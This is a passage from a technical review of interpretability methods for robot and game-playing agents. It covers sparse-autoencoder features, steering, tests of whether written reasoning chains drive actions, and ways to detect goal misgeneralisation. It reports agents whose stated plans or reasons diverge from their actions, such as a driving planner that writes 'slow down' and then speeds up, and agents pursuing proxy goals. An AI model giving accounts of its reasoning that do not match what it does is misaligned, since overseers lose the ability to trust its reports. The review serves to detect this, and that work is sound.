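The trained features have no names. To find one for a concept such as "bowl", Grant and colleagues compared episodes of tasks that involve a bowl with episodes of tasks that don't. They took each feature's highest activation across the action positions and scored the feature f by

score = d_f × freq_f.

Here d_f is an effect size, the difference between the two groups' average activations divided by their standard deviation. The term freq_f is the share of samples in which the feature is among the 64 active ones. A feature with an effect size of 3 that is active in 2% of samples scores 0.06. One with an effect size of 1.5 that is active in 40% scores 0.6, so it gets the label. The frequency term excludes features too rarely active to have much influence, but it also lowers the score of a feature that responds only to a brief event, such as the moment of grasping.

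This method produced 79 concepts, some with high accuracy. In LIBERO-10, the best feature for "interact" perfectly separated the one task that uses the concept from the other nine. But most LIBERO-10 tasks have their own scene, so a feature that responded to the scene would do equally well, and at least one of the thousands of available features is likely to do this. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labelled features turned out to encode general movements.

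A feature may also be a memory of particular demonstrations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) found features for basic movements and for meanings, but also features specific to single episodes. They measured how many episodes a feature appears in, how often it switches on, how long it stays on and how strongly. A "bowl" feature that is active in only a few of the episodes with bowls may be a memory of those episodes. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three more measures and trains a classifier on hand-checked features to sort the rest automatically.

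Swann and colleagues report that fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while using larger datasets or protecting the backbone from the action expert's training signal favoured general features.

### Why a low reconstruction error is not enough

An autoencoder is useful for explaining a policy only if it preserves the information the policy uses. Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing h with its reconstruction ĥ while the robot worked. They compared autoencoders that encode each action token separately with ones that encode the average of all action tokens and copy the result back to every position.

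| Policy | Success without autoencoder | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens | Variance missed, separate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% | 0.8% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 1.0% |

Averaging ruined π0.5, even though the autoencoder captured at least 95% of the variance. Averaging gives all 50 action positions the same vector, so the policy can't distinguish the approach to an object from the end of the task. The autoencoder had learned to reconstruct this average, so even a perfect reconstruction would lack the differences between positions.

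SmolVLA was unaffected. Grant and colleagues conclude that its action tokens differ little from one another, but the test was also less disruptive in this model. They replaced only what one component adds to the hidden state at each layer and left the rest unchanged, so the rest could still carry differences between positions.

How the reconstruction goes back into the network matters for other policies too. When the researchers kept the original hidden state and added only the autoencoder's edit, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with averaging rose from 0% to 73.3% at one layer. They report no such test for π0.5. Their account of X-VLA and GR00T is inconsistent. They say in the introduction that these policies tolerate averaging if the original state stays in place, but in the results section they say that all the averaged figures come from full replacement.

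Even without averaging, reconstruction error poorly predicts how much an autoencoder will reduce a model's success rate. X-VLA's autoencoders left only 0.8% of the variance unexplained but lowered its success rate by 45 percentage points, while OpenVLA-OFT's left nine times as much unexplained and lowered its success rate by 15 points. In the original OpenVLA, autoencoders that explained 87% to 96% of the variance reduced success to zero at every layer except the last. That model selects each number in an action from 256 bins, so a small error can lead it to select the wrong bin, and these mistakes accumulate over the action's seven numbers.

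Squared error weights all directions in the latent space equally, but the action depends on some more than others. A small reconstruction error e = ĥ − h changes the action by about J·e, where J is the matrix of the action's derivatives with respect to the activations. Suppose the gripper moves 5 cm per unit along one direction and doesn't respond to another. An error of 0.1 along the first moves the gripper by 0.5 cm, while an error of 1 along the second has no effect, even though its squared error is 100 times larger. An autoencoder could therefore reconstruct 99% of the variance and still lose the direction that identifies the target.

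The agent succeeds more often when the autoencoder allows more active features. In tests at two layers of π0.5's action expert, success across the four LIBERO suites was 45% with 32 active features and 85% with 128, the latter about the same as without an autoencoder. But anyone inspecting the agent then has four times as many active features to explain at each step.

The choice between encoding tokens separately and averaging them also depends on which information the researcher wants to keep. In X-VLA, averaging preserved the robot's ability to act, but not the instruction. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless words and added the missing information back to the hidden states. The robot did the chosen task in 54 of 90 episodes when those states had passed through an autoencoder for separate tokens, compared with 2 when averaging was used.

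### What removing a feature can show

To remove a feature, Grant and colleagues set its activation to zero and add only the resulting change to the hidden state:

h_new = h + Wᵀ·(z_edited − z)

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays unchanged. Removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of concept-task pairs for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

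Grant and colleagues attribute this to several features redundantly encoding each concept. The label may also be wrong, or the policy may not need the concept for that task. In LIBERO-Object, removing features chosen by their contrast score left π0.5's success at 93%, while removing features chosen for their correlation with the robot's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points.

The differences between policies may partly be chance. Suppose a feature does nothing, and an inspector runs a policy ten times with it and ten times without it. If the policy has a 98% chance of success on each run, the two success counts will be equal about 70% of the time. If the chance is 70%, they will be equal only about 20% of the time. The least reliable policy, SmolVLA, would then appear the most sensitive to removing features, unless the simulator reproduced the same runs exactly.

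Large effects can be just as uninformative. At most layers of π0.5's action expert and GR00T's action module, at least 40% of removals reduced the policy's success by half or more. Grant and colleagues also cite *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, where suppressing features that coincide with events in the robot's behaviour lowered the success of OpenVLA and π0.5. If removing a "bowl" feature also stops the robot from picking up bottles, every movement may depend on that feature. A better test is to compare bowl and bottle tasks in the same scene and record which object the robot reaches.

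Removing features from GR00T only in the early part of an episode lowered success by 29.7 points, almost as much as removing them throughout (30.5), while removing them in the middle or at the end lowered it by about 14. This could be because the policy settles on its target early, or because a robot that starts badly cannot recover.

### Steering how the robot moves

Steering a feature means multiplying its activation by a chosen factor or adding to it. Multiplication can't activate a feature that is at zero, so making a robot go for a bowl it is ignoring may require adding to the bowl feature's activation.

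The results are easier to interpret if we separate manner features, which change how the robot carries out a task, from objective features, which change its goal. Speed and lift height are part of the manner, and the choice of object is part of the objective. How the robot grips an object is usually part of the manner, unless the instruction specifies the grip.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered manner without an autoencoder. A feed-forward layer, the component of a transformer that processes each token on its own, adds up fixed vectors wᵢ, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron:

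output = Σ fᵢ(x)·wᵢ

Comparing each wᵢ with the words in the model's vocabulary gives the neuron a label without any robot data. Häon and colleagues grouped neurons whose closest words suggested "slow" or "fast" and fixed their activations at a chosen value.

In simulation, steering with "fast" neurons moved OpenVLA's gripper 27.7% further on average than steering with "slow" ones. The effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was absent in at least one setting, although Häon and colleagues call it consistent.

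They also tested π0-FAST, a version of π0 that produces actions as tokens, on a real UR5 arm. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in speed or lift height, without mentioning these differences in the instructions. Activating the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, and activating the "slow" neurons produced the slowest movements. Both had more effect than adding the word to the instruction, while activating random neurons made little difference. Activating the "high" or "fast" neurons produced movements much like the unmodified policy's, possibly because those were already high and fast. The speed result is less direct than the height result because the arm carried out the unmodified model's actions while the researchers measured the speed of the actions the steered model predicted.

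Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, used a linear probe to decide how much to steer. The probe predicts a quantity, such as lift height, from the average of the backbone's token vectors. If the prediction ξ exceeds a limit ξ_max, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back to the limit:

u = (ξ_max − ξ)·w / ‖w‖²

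Suppose the probe, with weights w = (0.03, 0.04), predicts a lift of 0.14 m and the limit is 0.10 m. Then ‖w‖² = 0.0025 and u = −(0.04/0.0025)w = −16w = (−0.48, −0.64), which lowers the prediction by 0.04 m to the limit. The controller adds the same u to every token, so it preserves the differences between tokens, which are lost in the autoencoders that average.

In 100 simulated episodes per method, the controller kept π0.5 within an upper limit of 10 cm or above a lower limit of 20 cm much more often, and π0.5 still completed most tasks. Häon and colleagues' method met the upper limit about 74% of the time but never met the lower limit. Clipping the motor commands also worked well, so an operator wouldn't need access to π0.5's hidden states to enforce such a limit.

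### Steering what the robot goes for

Buurmeijer and colleagues used the same controller to influence the robot's grip and its choice of object. The table shows how often π0.5 did what the experimenters preferred. They ran 100 simulated episodes for the wine bottle and 50 episodes on a real arm for each of the other tasks.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Controller |
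|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold the coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Take the banana, not the fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Take the glass bowl, not the plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The formula guarantees that the probe's prediction reaches the preferred range, but the robot still gripped the bottle or mug the wrong way in about a quarter of the episodes. The unmodified policy took each object about half the time, so the controller achieved its seemingly perfect object choices without having to override a strong preference.

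It is also unclear what the controller steered. The probe was trained on 50 unmodified runs, so it could use anything that distinguished runs ending with the banana from those ending with the fork. If the banana was usually on the left, the direction might represent "reach left". Swapping the two objects' positions would test this, but Buurmeijer and colleagues report no such test.

The same doubt applies to sparse features. Grant and colleagues report that Swann and colleagues used them to steer π0.5's choice of object on a real robot while its instruction was empty. This shows that the features can influence the choice without competing words. But Grant and colleagues argue that steering a single feature can't show whether it represents an object or the object's usual location, because the two vary together in the training data.

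Some of the best evidence that sparse features carry a goal comes from a LIBERO-Goal experiment on π0.5. The experimenters replaced the instruction with meaningless words, then restored the goal by adding one direction to the backbone's hidden states. At layer 5, that direction led to 74 successes in 150 episodes. A direction built from only 32 sparse features led to 64, so it kept most of the effect. But the experimenters added all 32 features together, so the result doesn't show that any one of them represents the goal.

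Features that identify the goal don't necessarily control it. Grant and colleagues found 20 of the 1,024 units in the last layer of π0.5's expert that helped distinguish four tasks with 72% accuracy. They copied these units' values from a run of one task into a run of another, using five pairs of tasks. In three pairs, the robot still completed the instructed task every time, and in a fourth it did so 67% of the time. The expert's last layers mostly specify a movement, so researchers who want to change the goal should look in earlier layers. Grant and colleagues also note that attempts to steer meaning through the feed-forward layers failed in the work on event-grounded autoencoders.

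According to Grant and colleagues, COAST, a 2026 method by Miao and colleagues, moves the hidden states at one layer towards a subspace found in successful runs, which raised success at the instructed task in π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. COAST changes neither manner nor objective in the sense above, so the improvement shows that hidden states affect how well a robot does its task. It doesn't show that an inspector has found the features that select the task.

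The evidence for features that control how a robot moves is reasonably good, at least for slower and lower movements. Editing features for what the robot pursues can supply a missing goal or settle an open choice, but none of these experiments made a robot go after one object when clearly told to fetch another. To test that, a researcher could ask for the bottle while strengthening a "bowl" feature, with both objects in reach, and then repeat the test with the objects swapped. If the robot goes to the bowl both times, the feature probably represents the bowl and not a place. Equally large edits to random features, and to the feature for a third object, would show whether the effect is specific to the bowl feature.

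None of these studies examined an agent trained by reinforcement learning, but BabyAI would allow a more precise version of the method. An eightfold autoencoder on the small agent's 128 memory units would have 1,024 features. The inspector could compute the contrast score from individual steps instead of whole tasks, comparing steps where the green ball is the current objective with steps where it isn't. Using both "ball before box" and "box before ball" in the same rooms would prevent the scene or the elapsed time from determining the label. As with patching, the inspector would have to repeat any edit at every step.

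## Checking an objective that the agent states in words

Some agents write sentences about what they are going to do. These sentences are much easier to read than hidden states, and researchers don't have to guess labels for them. But a sentence such as "I am going to the green ball" may be only a justification produced alongside an action that has another cause. How much the sentence can reveal depends first on whether the part of the network that chooses the action receives it.

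### Where the text enters

*Learning with Latent Language* (Andreas, Klein and Levine, 2017) trains an agent to describe a task in words and then act on that description. The agent looks for buried treasure on two-dimensional maps. In each task, the treasure lies at a fixed offset from some landmark, but the agent doesn't know the landmark or the offset. It first learns to follow people's descriptions of such locations by imitating expert policies on 250 tasks. On a new task, it generates 100 descriptions of its own, tries each for about ten episodes and keeps the one that earns the most reward. Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the policy.

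With w for the description and x for what the agent observes, the probability of each action a follows

π(a | x, w) ∝ e(w)ᵀ · W_a · r(x).

Here e and r are networks that encode the description and the observation, and W_a is a learned matrix for action a. The agent acts on w as it would on a person's instruction, and nothing else in its input indicates where to dig, so it normally goes to the wrong place when the description is wrong.

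However, the agent keeps whatever description works, even if a person would interpret it differently than the agent does. In an image-classification experiment in the same paper, the model classified 70% of test images correctly (chance is 50%), although its descriptions rarely matched the true concepts. In the treasure hunt, fine-tuning could widen this gap, because it changes the policy's weights but not the description.

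Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, used language as an added output instead. Their agents learned by imitation on BossLevel, BabyAI's hardest level, from a version of the platform's bot that also outputs each step of its plan as a sentence. For the goal "open a purple door and put the purple box next to the grey ball", one step might be "open the grey door". An encoder turns the goal and the observations into hidden states z. From these, a policy π predicts the next action and a separate decoder g predicts the current step:

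L = −Σ log π(action | z) − λ · Σ log g(words of the step | z)

The weight λ sets how much the sentences count. With 50,000 demonstrations, predicting them raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 70.3%.

The policy never receives the decoder's sentence, so an error in the sentence can't affect the action. Deleting the decoder after training wouldn't change the agent's actions. In this respect, the decoder resembles the probe that van der Meer and colleagues trained together with their agent. Hejna and colleagues contrast the decoder with a hierarchy, in which one model writes the next step and another carries it out. In a hierarchy, writing "red door" instead of "blue door" would probably make the agent fail the task.

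A decoder can also write plausible steps without tracking what the agent is doing. In BabyAI, models given only the goal predicted 86.4% of the words correctly, compared with 92.4% for models also given the observations.

Many recent agents instead write a reasoning chain z, then choose the action given the chain, the observation and the instruction:

π(a, z | o, ℓ) = π(z | o, ℓ) · π(a | z, o, ℓ)

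The last term still contains o and ℓ, so training could produce a policy that relies entirely on the chain, one that ignores it, or anything in between. Determining whether an error in the chain changes the action therefore requires an experiment.

### Crossing the instruction with the reasoning chain

DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy, writes a new chain of thought every ten simulation steps and then generates the next ten actions. When told to turn on the stove, it wrote that the stove was on the table, that the robot had to turn the stove's knob, and that the arm was in position. Trinh and colleagues tested whether the actions depend on this kind of text.

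A program replaced each object name in a text with another from a list of 29, so that "turn on the stove" became, for example, "turn on the cream cheese box". The experiment applied this program to the instruction, the chain, both or neither on the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 600 episodes for each combination.

To pair an altered instruction with a correct chain, they gave the policy the current image and the true instruction, kept the chain it wrote and discarded its actions. The policy then chose new actions from the image, the altered instruction and the kept chain. They repeated this every ten steps so that the chain fitted the current scene. When both the instruction and the chain were to be altered, the policy wrote its own chain from the altered instruction.

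| Instruction | Reasoning chain | Expected if the chain had no effect | Expected if the instruction acted only through the chain | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| correct | altered | 97.3% | about 11.5% | 76.5% |
| altered | altered | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| altered | correct | 11.5% | 97.3% | 59.3% |

The "expected" columns extrapolate the rates measured for matching texts to the mixed cases under two extreme assumptions, both of which fail.

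Restoring the correct chain under an altered instruction raised success by 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). Success rose in all ten tasks, which would happen about once in 1,024 tries if the chain had no effect and success on each task were equally likely to rise or fall. The image can't explain the gain, because the LIBERO-Goal scene is compatible with every task.

The recovery was incomplete, though. Before running this combination, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would be 5 to 15 points below the clean runs, but it was 38.0 points below. Altering only the chain lowered success by 20.8 points, so the robot still did what the instruction asked in about three quarters of the episodes.

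The chain mattered more when the instruction was wrong than when it was right, which makes sense if either text can supply the target when the other doesn't. Averaging each text's effect over both versions of the other gives a rough division of the total loss of 85.8 points:

- chain: (47.8 + 20.8) / 2 = 34.3 points
- instruction: (38.0 + 65.0) / 2 = 51.5 points

This division is only rough because the altered chains were made in different ways. When the instruction was correct, the program changed the names in a finished chain, but when the instruction was altered, the policy wrote a whole new chain to fit that instruction.

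Averages also hide large differences between tasks. The correct chain raised success at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack only from 0% to 10.0%.

The 20.8-point drop may understate how easily a wrong chain can redirect the robot. Most names on the list refer to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene, so an altered chain often described something impossible. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove and only the chain was wrong. The robot succeeded in the three where the chain named an absent object (a basket, a moka pot or milk). In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five episodes of one task can only suggest a pattern, and the main results don't show what the robot did when it failed.

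It is also unclear how much of the recovery came from supplying a correct chain and how much from removing a wrong one. Trinh and colleagues didn't test an empty chain, which would separate the two effects. Inserting a chain also changed the input format slightly. In a check at one time step, reinserting the policy's own chain changed the first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the action's largest movement component. They didn't measure how this format change affects success.

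In an earlier run across all four LIBERO suites, altering the chain lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal, 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. A chain may therefore have little effect in a scene that already identifies the task. These experiments tested one policy that had already been trained, so they can't show whether imitation or reinforcement learning makes a policy depend on its chain.

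Other policies depend on the chain and the instruction to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which GraspVLA received a chain for one task and an instruction for another. It completed the chain's task in 94.2% of trials and the instruction's in none. They also cite Zawalski and colleagues, who kept a correct instruction and rewrote the chain once per run using a person's feedback. Success on their hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%.

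### Why dependence is not yet faithfulness

An action can depend on a chain even when the reason stated in the chain is false. Suppose a policy always chooses the bowl because it handled the bowl most in training. It writes "The instruction asks for the bowl, so I will pick up the bowl", then picks up whichever object the last word names. Changing the chain to "plate" would send the robot to the plate, so the action depends on the chain. But the stated reason is false, because the policy would have written "bowl" whatever the instruction was. Trinh and colleagues changed object names, which tests whether the chain influences the target but not whether the stated reasons are true.

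Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy selects its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, writing out its reasoning might help a driving model notice a pedestrian, even if the model brakes for a reason it did not write down.

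The paper's driving policy writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, such as "keep lane", before it outputs a path. Under the paper's strictest definition, each step causes the next, and the path depends only on the manoeuvre. Replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must then produce a right turn, because the camera image can affect the path only through the manoeuvre.

That requirement is too strict if taken literally, because a car also needs images of the road to make the turn. For an inspector, it seems enough that the text determines the manoeuvre or the target while the image guides the movement.

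Foutter and colleagues consider this kind of intervention impractical for training, so they instead have a model check five pairs for consistency. It judges, for example, whether the description fits the image and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre. A policy that is faithful in their sense would pass all five checks, but so would one that computed its path from the image alone and wrote matching text.

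A planner was trained on driving scenes from the United States, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning under different rewards. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

| Training | Path error | Outputs that passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for an accurate path | 4.17 | 43.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for matching an expert's reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% |
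| Reinforcement learning, rewards for an accurate path and for consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% |

Rewarding accurate paths also made the text more consistent, but more than half of the outputs still failed at least one check. Adding a reward for consistency improved consistency further but slightly reduced accuracy. Part of that gain may reflect how Google's Gemini judges consistency, because Gemini both labelled the training data for the model that gave the consistency reward and scored the results. On a sample of 100 chains, Gemini's judgments matched those of the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

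Using 200 samples, Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo, another driving model, before and after reinforcement learning. The later version often predicted better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse.

#### Adding a hazard to the picture

Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 of the German driving scenes, using an image generator to add a hazard such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. They used Gemini to judge whether the planner's text and its path were each a proper response to the hazard.

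| Planner | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded and matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for consistency | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Rewarded for an accurate path | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene with an added cyclist, the planner rewarded only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down, and then sped up.

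Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is between five of 66 scenes (7.6%) and three (4.6%). Some of the five could also be coincidence. The text responded in 12 scenes and the path in 21, so if the two were unrelated, they would both respond in about 12 × 21 / 66 ≈ 4 scenes.

Even with a larger sample, the cyclist might cause the sentence about braking and the braking itself through separate processes. The text would then match the path perfectly, but deleting the text would not change the path. Editing the picture can show that a statement responds to the right things, but testing whether the action depends on the statement requires changing the statement.

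### Plans that the actions do not carry out

A robot can also write a correct plan and then not follow it. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned π0 on LIBERO demonstrations with added text plans, using only supervised learning. The policy writes the full plan, the steps already finished and the next step. On familiar tasks its plans were 100% correct, and most failures happened because the robot's actions didn't follow them. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

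The policy could have written its perfect plans for the familiar tasks without using the instruction, because those tasks came from LIBERO-10, where the scene almost always identifies the task. The failures also differ in whether the plan matched what the gripper reached for. The plan stated the target correctly if the gripper reached for the soup and dropped it, but if the gripper went to the cream cheese, anyone relying on the plan to predict the target would have been wrong.

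Wu and colleagues try to make a robot's actions match its stated plan while the robot is running. Their program samples ten possible action sequences for the next step of the plan and runs each one in a copy of the simulator. A vision-language model compares the resulting image with the plan, and the robot executes the first sequence that the model judges to match.

This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over other methods on new combinations of familiar skills. With a changed background and camera viewpoint, success was only 45%, but still over 17% better than with the next-best method. A real robot has no exact copy of its surroundings to try things out in, so it would need a learned model or a detailed virtual replica.

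Wu and colleagues call a match between plan and outcome "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness". This is a weaker property than faithfulness in the sense used here, because selecting actions afterwards doesn't change how the policy produced them. Suppose a policy ignores its plan completely, and each random sequence happens to fulfil the plan 20% of the time. If the samples are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, at least one of ten will pass in

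1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

of cases. The robot would then usually do what the plan describes, even though the plan had no influence on any of the sampled actions. To find out whether the policy itself uses the plan, an inspector has to look at the actions before the selection.

### What the developers of two large agents report

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games by viewing the screen and using a simulated keyboard and mouse. When a user asked it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent wrote to itself that the red house down the street was the target, and then went there. It can also tell the user what it is doing and when it has finished. The developers say the agent uses its internal reasoning to modify its behaviour.

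The way the agent learned to reason gives some cause for caution. People's recorded games contain no reasoning, so Gemini Pro wrote some for a selection of successful recordings, fitting the text to the scene and the actions. An agent that imitates such text learns to write an account that suits the behaviour, which may differ from the player's actual reasons. The developers acknowledge a similar problem with some of the instructions in their data, which players added afterwards. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for completing tasks and answering questions correctly, and in some tasks also for following instructions.

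The developers measure success on game tasks with the game's internal state, on-screen signals or human raters. None of these measures shows whether an agent that went to a red house would still have gone there if its reasoning had named a blue one. This would be easy to test on a street with both houses by changing the colour in the reasoning but not in the instruction.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, presents a VLA trained on robot data together with text, images and video from the internet. The model writes thoughts such as "pick up the yellow tennis ball" or "move the gripper to the left" before the robot moves. In one run, a bottle slipped from the robot's right hand and landed near its left, and the next thought was to pick it up with the left hand. The developers report that the thoughts let people predict the robot's next steps, but they describe their evidence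 as qualitative.

They did compare the robot with its thinking switched on and off, and it made considerably more progress on multi-step tasks with thinking on. In Foutter and colleagues' terms, this shows that the reasoning is functional. Switching thinking off removes all the text at once, so the comparison can't show whether the robot would follow a particular thought if someone changed it.

The developers also counted failures in a larger system, in which a separate model plans and the VLA carries out each step. The planner issued a wrong plan or instruction in 9% of cases, and in another 9% the VLA failed to complete its step. This usefully compares plans with outcomes, but the plans came from the separate model rather than from the VLA's own thoughts.

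### A checking procedure

Suppose a BabyAI agent can reach both a green ball and a green box. It receives the instruction "go to the green ball before the green box" and writes "The instruction puts the ball first, so I will go to the green ball". An inspector can check this statement in three ways.

**Editing the statement.** The inspector first reinserts the agent's own sentence unchanged, to check that inserting text does not disrupt the agent's behavior. The inspector then tries a rewording, an empty text and a version with "box" in place of "ball", and records the first object the agent reaches, as in the swap test. If the agent goes to the box only when the sentence names the box, its choice of target depends on the sentence. Repeating the runs with "after" in the instruction shows whether the agent follows the instruction or the sentence when the two disagree.

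To test the stated reason, the inspector changes only the first half of the sentence, to "The instruction puts the box first", and lets the agent write the rest. If the agent still concludes that it will go to the ball, the reason probably didn't affect that conclusion. Agents that predict their instruction as a separate output, like Hejna and colleagues', don't need any of these edits, because the predicted sentence can't affect the action.

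The inspector moves the objects in the scene so that the box is nearer to the agent than the ball. The instruction hasn't changed, so the agent should write the same sentence and choose the same target. If it goes to the box but still writes "ball", distance affects its choice in a way that the text doesn't mention. If both the sentence and the target change, the inspector repeats the run with the old sentence substituted for the new one. If the agent still goes to the box, distance affects its choice by a route that bypasses the text.

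Before the agent moves, the inspector saves the objective it states, then compares it with the first object the agent reaches. As with a probe, episodes in which the agent disobeys the instruction are the most informative. When the agent obeys, its behaviour matches the stated target even if the agent merely copied that target from the instruction.

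## Detecting a learned goal that differs from the instruction

An agent can use its instruction and store it in a readable form, yet still have learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which a reinforcement-learning agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, if a coin was always in the same place during training and is then moved, the agent may still avoid every obstacle but run to the wrong spot. An agent that got stuck on the obstacles would instead have lost capability.

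In an example from *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), agents earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key per box. In the test, they kept collecting keys long after they had enough for the boxes. According to the same paper, better planning can make this kind of failure worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

An agent can learn the wrong goal only if pursuing that goal worked during training. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives two possible conditions for this. Either the training environments were too uniform, or a proxy matched the intended goal in training but diverges from it later. In practice, uniform environments are often the reason the proxy matched. These definitions concern reinforcement learning, but demonstrations can also leave the goal ambiguous. In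 LIBERO-CF, the imitation-trained robots competently reached for a familiar object when told to fetch a different one.

### A wrong goal that passes the swap test

Suppose an agent trains in rooms that contain a red ball and a blue ball, and the red ball is always nearer. Half the instructions are "go to the red ball" and half are "go to the blue ball". A policy can earn the full reward without using the colour of either ball, by going to the nearer ball when the instruction contains "red" and to the farther ball when it contains "blue".

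When the blue ball is nearer and the instruction is to go to the red one, this policy walks to the blue ball. In familiar rooms, it passes the swap test every time. Probes and patches would also seem to confirm that it seeks the colour in its instruction, because "red ball" and "nearer ball" refer to the same object there.

The inspector can separate the two goals only in rooms where they require different actions. But moving the balls can change more than their distance. If the red ball was also always on the left in training, the agent may have learned "left" instead of "near". The table shows which ball each rule selects when the instruction specifies the red one.

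| Position of the red ball | Rule: colour | Rule: distance | Rule: side |
|---|---|---|---|
| near, left (as in training) | red | red | red |
| near, right | red | red | blue |
| far, left | red | blue | red |
| far, right | red | blue | blue |

Each rule produces a different column, and only the first row fails to distinguish the rules. Grant and colleagues suspected that π0.5's movements depend on fixed positions in the workspace, and a robot that behaves this way would follow a rule like the one in the last column. The inspector should repeat the test in all four rooms with the instruction "go to the blue ball", because otherwise a policy that always goes to red objects would look like one that obeys.

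The inspector also has to count the runs in which the agent reaches neither ball. Suppose the agent is told to go to the red ball in 40 rooms where that ball is far away, and it reaches the blue ball in 34 of them, the red ball in 2 and neither in 4. This is good evidence for a goal based on distance. If the agent had reached neither ball in 34 rooms, the rooms might just have been too unfamiliar for it.

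A policy may also weigh several features against each other. To measure this, the inspector can move the red ball away one step at a time. If the agent switches to the blue ball once the red one is five steps farther away, it uses both colour and distance, and it takes five extra steps to outweigh the colour.

The harder part is thinking of features such as "near" and "left" to test. If the training rooms are available, the inspector can compute how often each measurable feature would have picked out the correct object. A feature is a candidate for the learned goal if it did so in nearly every room, but not if it did so only half the time. Ten two-valued features give 1,024 possible layouts, so instead of testing them all, it is more practical to place the objects at random and check which features predict the agent's choice. This still misses any feature that nobody thought to measure.

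### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether one can predict an agent's goal in new scenes from the tasks it trained on. Their agents received no language instructions. Each was a convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters that received an image of an eight-by-eight maze and learned through PPO to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The reward was +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

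Brown and Young trained twelve agents on a single object each, one for every combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. For the tests, they put two objects into a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The tests added one new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair.

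Nothing in training determined what the agents should do with most of these pairs, yet their choices followed a pattern. Brown and Young gave every object a score V for each agent and assumed that the agent chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time.

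Overall, the agents favoured shape over colour, but the preference varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross preferred other crosses to other red objects, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to other diamonds. Black had the least influence, probably because the maze walls were black too. Hill and colleagues' language-trained agents favoured colour even after balanced training, so an inspector can't assume that one kind of feature always dominates.

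Agents also kept earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue objects and for diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross. When the two training objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it little about the new feature. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly made the agent value red more.

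#### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model of training, which they call latent policy gradients. In this model, every feature has a value, and an object's value v is the sum of its features' values. The modelled agent reaches the object, rather than nothing, with probability eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ). Training increases this probability by raising the values of the goal's features. A term that favours some randomness stops the rise once v reaches a fixed level v*.

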